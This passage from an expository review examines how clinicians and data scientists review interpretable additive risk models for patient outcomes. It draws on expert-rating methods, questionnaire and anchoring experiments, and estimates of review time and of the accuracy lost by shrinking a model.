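The first was a coding problem. The Glasgow Coma Scale is hard to use on a patient with a breathing tube. The database gave such patients the lowest possible score, so many appeared to be in a deep coma. Among patients without a tube who scored below 8, 28% died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube. The clinicians had judged patients with very low scores to be at high risk, which is correct for a real coma, but the group also included patients who scored low only because they had a tube. The researchers confirmed the explanation with the database's maintainers and a later version of the data.

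Breathing tubes also distorted the P/F ratio, the measure of lung function that had produced a misleading curve in several studies of MIMIC-II. The clinicians expected a high ratio to mean low risk. Above a ratio of about 337, only 4.6% of patients without a tube had died, which agrees with them. But about 60% of the patients in this range had a tube, and 13% of those patients died. The overall death rate was therefore

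$$0.60 \times 13\% + 0.40 \times 4.6\% = 9.6\%$$

The model had no feature for breathing tubes and was using the ratio partly as a substitute. The researchers had some help with this discovery, because Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan had told them that filled-in values were distorting the risk near the average ratio.

The researchers mostly blamed the clinicians for the remaining gaps. The clinicians had rated old age as more dangerous than it appeared in the data, and had underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin levels in the blood. The conclusion about age is open to doubt, because doctors may admit only the more robust people over 80 to intensive care, or treat them earlier. The clinicians could then be right about the risk that age adds and still disagree with the records. Similarly, a clinician who called asthma dangerous would have seemed to overestimate the risk of death from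 pneumonia.

### From judgements to a new model

Gennatas and colleagues also used the gaps to change the model. In the simpler version of their method, they dropped the rules with the largest gaps and trained the model again on the rest. A more gradual version keeps every rule but makes disputed ones costly to use. In its basic form, it chooses the rule weights $c_k$ that minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_k \frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k}\,|c_k|$$

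where $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the two ranks for rule $k$ and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the clinicians count against the data. Suppose two rules each have a gap of 40 places. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first rule and 1.0 for the second, the penalties are 80 and 40. The method thus gives more force to a judgement that the clinicians share, which is a drawback when they share a mistake.

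The researchers tested the simpler version on three sets of patient records. Dropping disputed rules lowered the ROC-AUC on held-out patients from MIMIC-II, but raised it on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on patients treated from 2008 to 2012. The benefit disappeared when they kept only the 53 rules for which clinicians' judgments most closely matched the data. With suitable filtering, the model also reached its best performance on the recoded records after training on about 400 patients instead of 800.

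These results support the idea that clinicians can identify patterns that will not hold when the records change, but they are less informative about changes in medicine. The hospital switched its record-keeping software in 2008, so the later patients differed both in how staff recorded their data and in their treatment. When the researchers trained and tested the model on the recoded data, filtering the rules no longer reduced the number of patients needed. None of the three tests could show whether the clinicians had corrected a treatment effect, because all the patients had received the hospital's usual care.

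A later study found a much smaller benefit. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used the method to predict whether children in intensive care were ready to have their breathing tubes removed. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists judged 46 rules in a median of 20 minutes. Dropping the three most disputed rules raised the ROC-AUC from 0.791 to 0.799 at a second hospital but lowered it from 0.817 to 0.814 at the original one. The researchers consider the improvement too small to matter clinically. They had no separate data for choosing how many rules to drop, so they reported results for seven adjusted models, of which 0.799 is the best.

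The most disputed rule in that study shows how hard it can be to tell whether the model or the clinicians are wrong. The rule described children who, 12 hours after the tube went in, were slightly less sedated than average. None of these children in the training data had the tube successfully removed 12 hours later, yet the clinicians rated their chances as better than average. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the time as the moment when doctors tried to remove the tube. But in the two test sets, 20% and 40% of these children had the tube successfully removed, so the zero in the training data was misleading too.

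*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which experts revised rules as well as scoring them. The alarm system, from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, warns of dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen. Three experts scored 389 rules for medical plausibility, and the researchers reduced the set to 180. Then 15 experts looked at the patients who had triggered each rule, along with their vital signs over the previous three hours, and voted on changes to the rule's conditions. Unlike the Münster reviewers, these experts could see the patients behind each part of the model.

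The experts' scores had less influence on which 180 rules were kept than the description suggests. The researchers say they removed a rule if it had the lowest plausibility score and ranked in the bottom third for accuracy. At most 130 of the 389 rules can be in the bottom third, so this criterion cannot explain all 209 removals. The researchers also excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling, which may account for the rest.

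On American patients, the revised system had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the best version of the original random forest. But the median time between its first correct alarm and the emergency was 20 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for that random forest, which also caught slightly more emergencies. After the experts revised the rules, the researchers re-optimised the thresholds, so the study can't separate the experts' contribution from the effect of this tuning. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (2024), a condition that experts added to one rule similarly made its alarms more precise but caused it to miss more cases.

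### Does judging first prevent invented explanations?

Clinicians who judge before seeing the learned effect cannot make up a reason for it or defer to it, so this order should remove both habits that troubled the Münster team, at least while the clinicians give their ratings. No one appears to have tested this by having similar clinicians review the same model, some judging before they see the learned effects and others after.

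Ranking may also catch faults that a reader of curves would accept, because it compares the size of a risk as well as its direction. In the invented pneumonia example, a dangerous condition contributed exactly zero to predicted risk because 72% of patients with it received intensive care. A reviewer might overlook the zero, but a clinician asked beforehand would probably rate the condition as dangerous, and the disagreement with the model would be visible.

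Researchers can still invent explanations for the gaps once they see them. Gennatas and colleagues could check their explanation of the coma scores against further data, but they had no such check for their view that clinicians overestimate the danger of old age. It would help to write down each explanation and the evidence that could refute it, such as treatment records or a count of miscoded patients, before deciding whether to change the model.

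The method also gives less detail than a curve. Clinicians rate a group as a whole, so they can't point to a sudden jump at a round number or a dip at very high values. The researchers compared the ratings with each group's overall death rate, which also reflects other illnesses, rather than with the rule's contribution to the model. To adapt the method to an additive model, reviewers could rate several ranges of a feature, or sketch the curve they expect, before seeing the learned curve. They would still need to look at the learned curve afterwards. Someone found the clotting-time problem while looking at a histogram, and ratings alone might not have exposed it.

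### Review in recent clinical studies

Few developers seem to have adopted either approach. In 2022, Hegselmann and colleagues cited a survey of 42 studies that applied explainable AI to patient records. Nine used models that people can read directly, and only three reported that experts had confirmed the results. Three EBM studies from 2026 suggest that reading a model and publishing its curves is still more common than formally reviewing it.

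Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, trained an EBM to predict heart injury after surgery at the University Hospital Tübingen. They used 9,824 operations, training the model on those from 2014 to 2021 and testing it on those from 2022 and 2023. They show the curves for age, white blood cells and haemoglobin and discuss their medical meaning. They suspect, for example, that a small rise in risk at very high haemoglobin comes from sparse data. That suspicion could lead a reviewer to flatten the curve, but their methods and results describe no such edit and no systematic review of the other terms.

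Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say their model's curves can be inspected directly. The model, an EBM with ten pairwise terms, was trained and tested on 387,407 emergency visits to predict whether doctors will admit a patient. The methods explain in detail how they kept post-decision information out of the model, but include no step in which clinicians inspect the curves and decide which to keep.

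The third study used a computed audit instead of clinical review. In *Pre-Deployment Audit of Actionability and Equity in Severe Tooth Loss Prediction*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people whom an EBM rated as high-risk could lower their scores through realistic changes. Their program allowed changes such as from smoker to former smoker, but not changes to age or income. Only 10.5% of the high-risk adults in the held-out data could get below the threshold through permitted changes, which is useful to know before basing advice on the model. But the audit does not check the model's curves, so a distorted curve for smoking would also distort the audit's results.

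When clinicians take part, they often assess individual cases or rate explanations. In *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026), one physician with over thirty years of experience examined the predictions for 20 patients, including some incorrect ones, and found many of the predicted increases in risk plausible. Such a review can reveal how a model fails at the bedside, but a fault that affects one patient in a hundred will probably not appear among 20 cases. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians scored explanations on seven questions, with averages from 3.60 to 4.60. High scores show that clinicians found the explanations understandable and consistent with their experience, but not that anyone looked for faults. An explanation that matches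 a mistaken belief the clinicians share would also score well.

The pattern extends to models that people cannot read directly. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026), a systematic review of research on sepsis, found 64 studies that used explanation methods. Most of these studies ranked the model's features by importance after training, and few connected the explanations to treatment decisions or clinicians' behaviour. A physician can learn from such a ranking that creatinine matters without learning that predicted risk falls at the highest creatinine levels.

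Some developers instead build medical knowledge into the model before training. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) describes a model in which higher creatinine can never lower the predicted risk of kidney injury. This constraint prevents some implausible reversals, so reviewers do not have to find them. However, like forcing a trained curve to rise, it does not recover the risk that the sickest patients would face without treatment.

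## Controlled experiments: reading curves, agreeing on faults, catching mistakes

Experiments can come closer than field studies to counting the faults reviewers miss, because researchers can give many people the same material, sometimes with known faults in it, and compare their responses.

Reviewing a model takes three abilities, which experiments have mostly measured separately. To review the asthma term in the pneumonia model, a physician has to read it correctly and see that it lowers the predicted risk. The physician then has to judge whether the term should stay in a model that will guide admissions. The physician usually also has to notice the problem without prompting, because the term is one of 56, or one line in a patient's score. Someone who reads graphs well may still be poor at judging them or at noticing a fault.

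### Reading the curves

Two years before the whole-model review in Münster, Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether doctors at the same hospital could read an additive model. Twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive-care department volunteered. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents. After watching a ten-minute video, they filled in a questionnaire about four curves and four heat maps, each showing one term from a model that predicts death among intensive-care patients. The team that prepared the questionnaire, which included two doctors, chose four terms that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

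The doctors first read values off each graph, such as the risk at a breathing rate of 37.93 per minute. They answered correctly 91% of the time, and most errors came from rounding or reading the neighbouring interval. Hegselmann and colleagues consider this task a very weak test of understanding.

The doctors then marked statements about each graph as true or false. One statement was that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. The doctors got 83% of the 360 answers right. Guessing would give 50%, so 83% is about what they would score if they knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. The paper gives a margin of two percentage points, which is too small because it treats the 360 answers as independent when they came from only 12 people.

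On a seven-point scale, the doctors' median rating of their own understanding was "certain", the second-highest level. The most confident group, doctors with a scientific background, scored 82% on the statements, while the less confident specialists scored 89%. With four doctors in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, about one answer in six was wrong, and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the graphs.

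The doctors did about as well on terms that contradicted medical knowledge as on terms that followed it, so they do not seem to have misread the graphs to fit their expectations. They also did about as well on heat maps as on curves, even though the later review team removed all five of its model's pairwise terms as impossible to interpret. Both results can be right, because a doctor can find the darkest area of a heat map without knowing why that combination of values should be dangerous.

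Reading a graph correctly also depends on its labels. The questionnaire gave risks in "log10-odds", but the paper converts the model's baseline of −2.48 to a probability of 7.71%, which is only correct for natural logarithms. If the curves used the same scale as the baseline, a score of +0.15 multiplied the odds of death by 1.16, but a doctor who trusted the label would have calculated 1.41. None of the questions could have revealed this discrepancy, because the doctors only had to find and compare numbers on the axis.

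### Agreeing on which terms to keep

For each term, the doctors also answered the question that matters most in a review: "Would you include this risk function for in-hospital mortality prediction?" Hegselmann and colleagues measured how far the answers agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of pairs of doctors' answers about the same term that differ. $D_e$ is the same share for pairs drawn at random from all the answers, regardless of term. Alpha is 1 if the doctors never disagree about a term.

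Overall, alpha was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), meaning that two doctors looking at the same term disagreed about as often as two doctors looking at different terms. Alpha was 0.21 among the doctors with a scientific background, −0.06 among the specialists and −0.12 among the residents, and none of these values is clearly different from zero.

Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question left much room for interpretation. They think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept many terms and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only terms that matched their medical knowledge.

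We can check this explanation by calculating alpha for invented patterns of answers. Each row of the table assumes that twelve doctors judge four sound terms and four faulty ones.

| Pattern | Doctors who keep each sound term | Doctors who keep each faulty term | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve keep only the sound terms | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Six keep everything, six keep only the sound terms | 12 | 6 | 0.28 |
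| Ten keep everything, two keep only the sound terms | 12 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Two-thirds judge each term correctly | 8 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Every term splits the doctors evenly | 6 | 6 | −0.08 |

If half of the doctors had been lenient and half strict, alpha would have been 0.28, well above the top of the confidence interval. Different standards alone can explain a value near 0.01 only if very few doctors were strict and most were willing to keep terms that contradicted medical knowledge. Otherwise, the doctors must also have disagreed about which terms contradicted it. The team that prepared the questionnaire had also found this hard to decide, especially for heat maps with only weak effects.

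The paper does not report how many doctors rejected each term, so readers cannot tell which pattern is closest to the truth. Alpha measures whether doctors agree, not whether they are right, so twelve doctors who all kept the same four faulty terms and rejected the sound ones would score a perfect 1.

Near-chance agreement is a serious problem for a safety check because the outcome depends on who does the checking. Two hospitals could review the same model and end up using different versions, each with a physician's approval. A review by a single team, like the later one in Münster, cannot reveal this problem. The seven data scientists who edited a loan model were similarly split over one curve.

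More reviewers would help if each is right more often than not. Suppose every doctor has a two-thirds chance of rejecting a faulty term, as in the fourth row, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would then reject the term 74% of the time with three doctors and 88% of the time with eleven. If each doctor's chance were one half, as in the last row, a larger panel would do no better than one doctor. An alpha of 0.01 is compatible with either case.

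The conditions of the study may have made agreement harder than necessary. The researchers asked about death in hospital but did not say what decision the prediction would inform, and whether a distorted curve does harm depends on that decision. They also left out the error bars and histograms to keep the graphs simple, so the doctors could not tell which bumps were based on only a few patients. The doctors worked alone and could not discuss their doubts. A study could give half of its doctors a specific use for the prediction and a written rule for removing terms, to test how much this would reduce disagreement.

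### Noticing a wrong prediction

A clinician who checks single predictions has to notice when one of them is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this ability in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. The participants were members of the public whom the researchers recruited online, and they estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The experiments are still relevant to patient risk because the model was additive, with a straight line for each feature:

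$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

Some participants saw these numbers on the screen, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also tested a second version of the model, which used six more features, such as the distance to the subway, and again showed its workings to only some participants. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

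In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group worked without a model.

The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a bad prediction. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The other was an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of $1,516,000, and the second and third bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of that.

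Seeing a model's coefficients helped people guess its predictions only when the model was small. People who saw the two-feature model guessed best, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, behind even those who saw none. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions.

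People who could see the model's workings corrected it less on the apartment with three bathrooms. The average difference was about $37,000, small compared with a prediction of $1.5 million. The table shows the size of this effect in all four experiments, calculated from the test statistics that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report.

| Experiment | People compared | How much less people corrected a visible model, in standard deviations |
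|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.19 means that if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw only the price would have made the larger correction about 55% of the time. For an effect of 0.37, it would be about 60% of the time. Seeing the workings did not help people catch the error, though they could still notice it.

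Whether people saw a prediction mattered more than how the researchers presented it. In the first experiment, people without a model priced the apartment with two bathrooms more accurately than people with a model, by nearly 0.6 standard deviations, although the model improved estimates for ordinary apartments. The researchers suspect anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If clinicians anchor in the same way, a wrong risk score could pull their judgement towards it, however clearly the display explains the score.

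The third and fourth experiments tested ways to make errors easier to catch. In the third, people estimated all twelve prices before learning there would be a model, and those who could see the model's workings no longer did worse than those who could not. This supports asking clinicians for their own judgement first, as Gennatas and colleagues did with their rules. But the evidence is indirect, because the third experiment also had a shorter practice phase and did not ask people to guess the model's predictions. The researchers did not randomly assign people to give their estimate before or after seeing the model.

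The fourth experiment did randomly assign half of the participants to see a red message that drew attention to the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message increased people's corrections by about a third of a standard deviation overall. For the apartment with three bathrooms, it also removed the difference between visible and hidden models.

The result was less clear for a more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. The difference was 0.35 without the message and 0.16 with it. Both the remaining 0.16 and the drop from 0.35 could be due to chance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. The researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, but a hospital would need to identify unusual patients before it could display such a message.

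These results may not carry over to physicians. A physician may immediately see that a low risk score is wrong for a patient who is struggling to breathe, while a layperson has no special reason to question a third bathroom. But the participants worked with prices in dollars and straight lines, which are easier to understand than contributions in log-odds and curves with jumps. They also judged single predictions and could not change the model.

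The study offers a more encouraging example for people who inspect a whole model. The researchers chose their trap apartments by reading the formula and realising that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they note would have been harder with a model they could not read. Seeing the coefficients helped them predict where the model would fail, even though it slightly hindered the people who were pricing apartments.

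### Data scientists and faulty data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a technology company inspect a model whose training data contained deliberate problems. The model used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants worked with an additive model and its curves. The other five used SHAP, which divides a more complex model's prediction into a share for each feature.

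After exploring the data and the model, the participants answered questions about the features that contained the problems. The researchers counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or mentioned a need for more testing.

| Problem in the data | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
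| Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |

Participants found a problem in 11 of 44 opportunities, or 25%. The paper reports a higher average, 2.5 issues out of six, because it includes two more questions that did not involve a fault in the data. One asked whether a model trained on records from 1994 would still work today, and ten people saw the difficulty. The 25% rate is low given that the questions directed participants to the right features and the scoring was generous. The paper combines the results for the two tools, so it gives no separate rate for additive models.

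The altered ages produced a sharp spike at 38, the same kind of fault as the misleading drop in the P/F ratio. One user of the additive model accepted the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person had read the curve correctly and noticed something odd, but took the graph as evidence that the pattern was real. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

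Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and the same two tools. People who saw the additive model's graphs answered questions about them more accurately than people who saw SHAP's, and found the task less tiring. But few participants in either group understood what the graphs measured. Only 1.9% could accurately describe the score axis on the graphs of single features, and another 7.5% were partly correct.

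The researchers swapped the feature names in some of the graphs shown to about half of the survey participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few expressed suspicion in writing, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the other participants did. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably. People who read the graphs more accurately tended to give lower ratings, which suggests that skill in reading graphs helps people notice faults, although it is far from sufficient.

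In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 119 machine-learning practitioners to five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. The group with graphs from an additive model answered 44% correctly and took 3.9 minutes, while the group without an interpretability tool answered 59% correctly and took 19.7 minutes.

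Random guessing would score 40%, because each question had five options and the researchers accepted two of them as correct. With only 24 people in the group, the score of 44% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Users of an interactive dashboard built on the same additive model scored 41% and found it harder work than the plain graphs.

People in the comparison group could write code to produce their own graphs, and many did. They could also open hints, one of which contained the chart that the other groups saw straight away, and they used about twice as many hints as the group with the additive model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reviewers do better without curves. The questions also mostly tested whether people understood the model, for example by asking which feature they would remove if they had to drop one, rather than whether they could find the faults in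 its data.

The experiment suggests that a ready-made graph encourages people to stop thinking once they have an answer that seems good enough, which the researchers call satisficing. Across all five groups, the people with the most accurate answers were less confident in them and more likely to think the data contained errors. More experience with machine learning did not make people less likely to settle for a plausible answer.

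Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, had observed similar behaviour in an easier setting. Gamut is an interactive program that displays an additive model's curves next to each feature's contribution to individual predictions. Twelve data scientists each used it to explore two models, on subjects such as house prices and heart disease. All could answer the researchers' questions, but they were eager to explain what they saw before asking whether it was correct.

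Participants in the Gamut study spent five minutes writing down their expectations before opening each model, and some then used the curves to confirm what they already believed. Writing down general expectations may therefore not be enough to stop reviewers from inventing explanations. Gennatas and colleagues asked for a rating of every rule, which is more specific and makes a disagreement harder to explain away. The Gamut study had no planted faults, so it did not measure how many errors participants would have caught.

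Data scientists know how filled-in values and duplicate features arise, so they should be better than physicians at recognising recording artefacts. They have no comparable advantage with a treatment effect, which a physician might recognise at once. The results are a warning about how easily people accept a graph, but a poor basis for estimating how many faults a physician would find.

### No detection rate for clinicians

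As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how often clinicians find the faults in an additive model. The questionnaire study of twelve doctors came closest, because four of its eight terms contradicted medical knowledge. If the researchers still have the doctors' original answers, those would show how many doctors rejected each of the four terms.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test in which researchers planted flaws in clinical prediction models, including explainable boosting machines. In one of these models, they reversed the effect of age, which changed the prediction for 96% of the patients in the training data. The auditor was a language model, but researchers could give the same altered models to physicians and count how many flaws they find.

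Such a study would also have to count the sound terms that physicians reject. Suppose a model has 60 terms, six of them faulty, and reviewers remove two-thirds of the faulty terms and one-third of the sound ones. They would remove four faulty terms and 18 sound ones. Their detection rate would be 67%, but most of the terms they removed would have been useful.

The choice of planted faults would also affect the result. Most physicians would probably notice a curve on which old age lowers risk. They would have a much harder time noticing a treatment effect that halves a contribution without reversing it, as in one version of the invented pneumonia condition. A study that planted only reversed effects would overestimate how well reviewers protect patients from effects that are halved.

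## Measurements of model size, accuracy and review time

Reviewers can find faults only in the terms they look at. Extra features often make a model more accurate, but they also give reviewers more to read, and the number of possible terms grows much faster than the number of features.

### How terms multiply

A model with $p$ features can have $p$ risk curves and $p(p-1)/2$ pairwise terms. The 46 pneumonia features allow 1,035 pairs, and the 714 features in one set of MIMIC-III data allow about 254,500. The MIMIC-III training data covered 14,681 intensive-care stays, so there were about 17 possible pairs per stay. *LIT-LVM* (2025) warns that a model with more pairs than patients can overfit even if the training method penalises large weights.

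Developers therefore keep only some of the pairs. The Münster team considered only pairs of features that already had a curve in the model, which cut the candidates from about a million to 3,160. InterpretML's default is less strict, at five pairwise terms per feature (Koike 2026, in *BAM*). With that setting, the pneumonia model that Caruana's group published would have 276 terms instead of 56.

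### How long a full review would take

The only measured pace for reviewing a whole additive model comes from the Münster review, in which one team reviewed 85 terms in four hours, or 2.8 minutes per term. The other times in this table are calculated from that team's pace.

| Model | Features | Possible pairs | Terms in the model | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, 2015 | 46 | 1,035 | 56 | 2.6 |
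| Münster, as reviewed | 80 | 3,160 | 85 | 4.0 (measured) |
| Münster, before selection | 1,423 | 1.0 million | 1,423 | 67 |
| Hospital readmission, 2015 | 3,956 | 7.8 million | 4,456 | 210 |

At this pace, three reviewers would each need more than five weeks of full-time work to review the readmission model. A hospital might do that once, but probably not each time the model is retrained.

The real times could be much shorter or longer. The clinicians who rated rules for Gennatas and colleagues took about 20 seconds per rule, and at that speed 4,456 terms would take 24 hours. But they worked alone, gave a single rating and did not have to agree on what to remove. Reviewers of a large model may also tire, and they have more correlated terms to compare.

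In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) measured how reading time grows with the number of graphs. They asked 305 people recruited online to study and memorise a model of house prices with 4, 8 or 12 features. In their fitted formula, the logarithm of reading time rises by a fixed amount with each graph. If the logarithm is natural, each additional curved graph adds about 14% to the time, so 12 graphs take nearly three times as long as 4. If every graph took the same time to read, 12 would take exactly three times as long.

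The formula cannot hold for large models, because it implies that 85 graphs would take more than 10,000 times as long as 12. Memorising house-price graphs is also a different task from looking for faults in a clinical model. The experiment is consistent with a constant pace for small models, but the times for 1,423 and 4,456 terms remain uncertain.

### Why some terms take longer than others

Two models with the same number of terms can demand very different amounts of effort. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, showed 144 risk curves without labels to 57 people who had passed a test of graph reading. The participants rated the mental effort of reading a curve from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve turns from rising to falling or back. It explained 86.4% of the variation in the curves'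 average ratings, using the formula

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377 \ln(1 + \text{kinks})$$

Kruschel and colleagues applied the formula to three curves for the same feature, each from a different kind of additive model. The curves had 4, 6 and 50 kinks, and their predicted effort ratings were 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. The choice of algorithm can therefore make a graph much harder to read. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the first kink adds almost a full point, while the twelfth adds only 0.11. In a preliminary analysis, more people misread values from curves with higher predicted effort.

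These ratings cover the effort of reading one curve without medical context. A yes-or-no term such as asthma is very easy to read, but a physician still has to decide whether treatment explains its effect on predicted risk.

The number of bins (intervals) also affects how jagged a curve looks. For the questionnaire study of twelve doctors, Hegselmann and colleagues used the software's default of 256 bins per feature. The software is designed to put about the same number of patients in each bin. As a result, some bins were too narrow to see on the screen where many patients had similar values, and wide bins gave outliers strange scores where there were few patients. The doctors complained most often about fluctuating curves and faint heat maps, with seven comments on each. The later Münster team made the bins larger, but some fluctuations remained. Larger bins can also blur a real jump at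 a treatment threshold, so making a curve easier to read may remove a clue for reviewers.

Reviewers also take longer on features that doctors seldom use, such as three-day trends, and on correlated features, whose curves they have to read together. The number of kinks in the curves doesn't reflect either difficulty.

### What a smaller model costs in accuracy

Two projects measured accuracy before and after shrinking a model to a size that people could review.

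| Data | Model | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Münster | 1,423 curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| Münster | 80 curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| MIMIC-III | 714 features with pairs | 0.533 | 0.872 |
| MIMIC-III | 34 features, all 561 pairs available | 0.468 | 0.852 |
| MIMIC-III | 34 features, 34 pairs | 0.456 | 0.850 |

In Münster, the smaller model had a 14% lower PR-AUC than the larger model but a higher ROC-AUC. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations that Hegselmann and colleagues report for the larger model (0.028 and 0.034), so the data do not show whether the smaller model was worse.

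On MIMIC-III, both PR-AUC and ROC-AUC fell. Cutting the features from 714 to 34 accounts for almost all of the loss. Cutting the feature pairs from 561 to 34 lowered PR-AUC by only another 0.012 and ROC-AUC by another 0.002. Having fewer pairs helps reviewers, because pairs are shown as heat maps, and heat maps caused trouble in Münster.

The 714 features came from 17 measurements, such as breathing rate, each summarized by six statistics in each of seven time windows. The smaller model kept only the average and standard deviation of each measurement over 48 hours. It could not distinguish a patient who was getting worse from one who was recovering if their averages and standard deviations were similar. Doctors had helped choose these two statistics because they were easy to understand.

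Replacing the curves with straight lines would have been a poor way to save reviewers' time. On MIMIC-III, logistic regression needed all 714 features to match the small additive model, with a PR-AUC of 0.474 and a ROC-AUC of 0.848. With 34 features, its PR-AUC was only 0.347 and its ROC-AUC 0.794. In Münster, the researchers trained a logistic regression with 130 features, which they guessed would take about as much effort to review as an additive model with up to 100 terms. Its PR-AUC was 0.092, well below the 0.130 of the additive model with 80 curves.

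Simplifying an additive model can reduce its accuracy, depending on the data. Abdul and colleagues simplified additive models for four non-medical datasets by smoothing some curves, straightening others and dropping the rest. On two datasets, they found versions that were as accurate as the full model and as easy to read as a short linear one. On another, they had to give up accuracy to make the model easier to read.

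### The readmission model

The second model in the 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, which happened in 8.9% of cases. The group trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Its 3,956 features included laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and earlier hospital stays. With 4,456 terms, the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.752 for logistic regression and 0.784 for boosted trees. The group chose not to shrink the model and does not report the accuracy of a smaller version.

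They looked at the six terms that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients, rather than reading the whole model. For the first patient, four of the six terms were counts of hospital stays over different periods, and the other two were an antibiotic and a heart drug. For the second, all six were drugs that suggested aggressive cancer treatment. The third was a typical patient with several low-risk conditions.

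The published scores show how much of each prediction these terms explain. The last column is the difference in log-odds between the patient's predicted risk and the overall readmission rate.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Sum of the six terms | Total of all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93.3% | +1.49 | +4.95 |
| Second | 92.6% | +1.54 | +4.86 |
| Third | 8.7% | +0.20 | −0.02 |

For the two high-risk patients, the six terms account for less than a third of the total. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain the predicted risk. They write that the second patient's six terms triple the odds of readmission, but their combined score of 1.54 multiplies the odds by more than four.

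The third patient's prediction is more informative for reviewers looking for faults. The six terms raise the score by 0.20, but the prediction is slightly below average, so the other terms must lower it by about 0.22 in total. A condition that looks safe because doctors treat it well would be among those other terms, which a list of the largest increases omits.

The three lists contain 18 different terms, or 0.4% of the model. They help a physician understand a patient's prediction, but they are not a review of the model. The researchers found interesting patterns elsewhere in the model, such as a lower risk of readmission among people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year. Many of them were dialysis patients, and the researchers attribute their low risk to regular care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could manage with fewer visits would make the same mistake as with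 asthma.

### Sorting terms by importance

For models too large to read in full, Caruana and colleagues recommend sorting the terms by importance, since a few terms usually matter much more than the rest. Reviewers would start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. This saves effort, but the usual measure of importance ranks rare conditions low.

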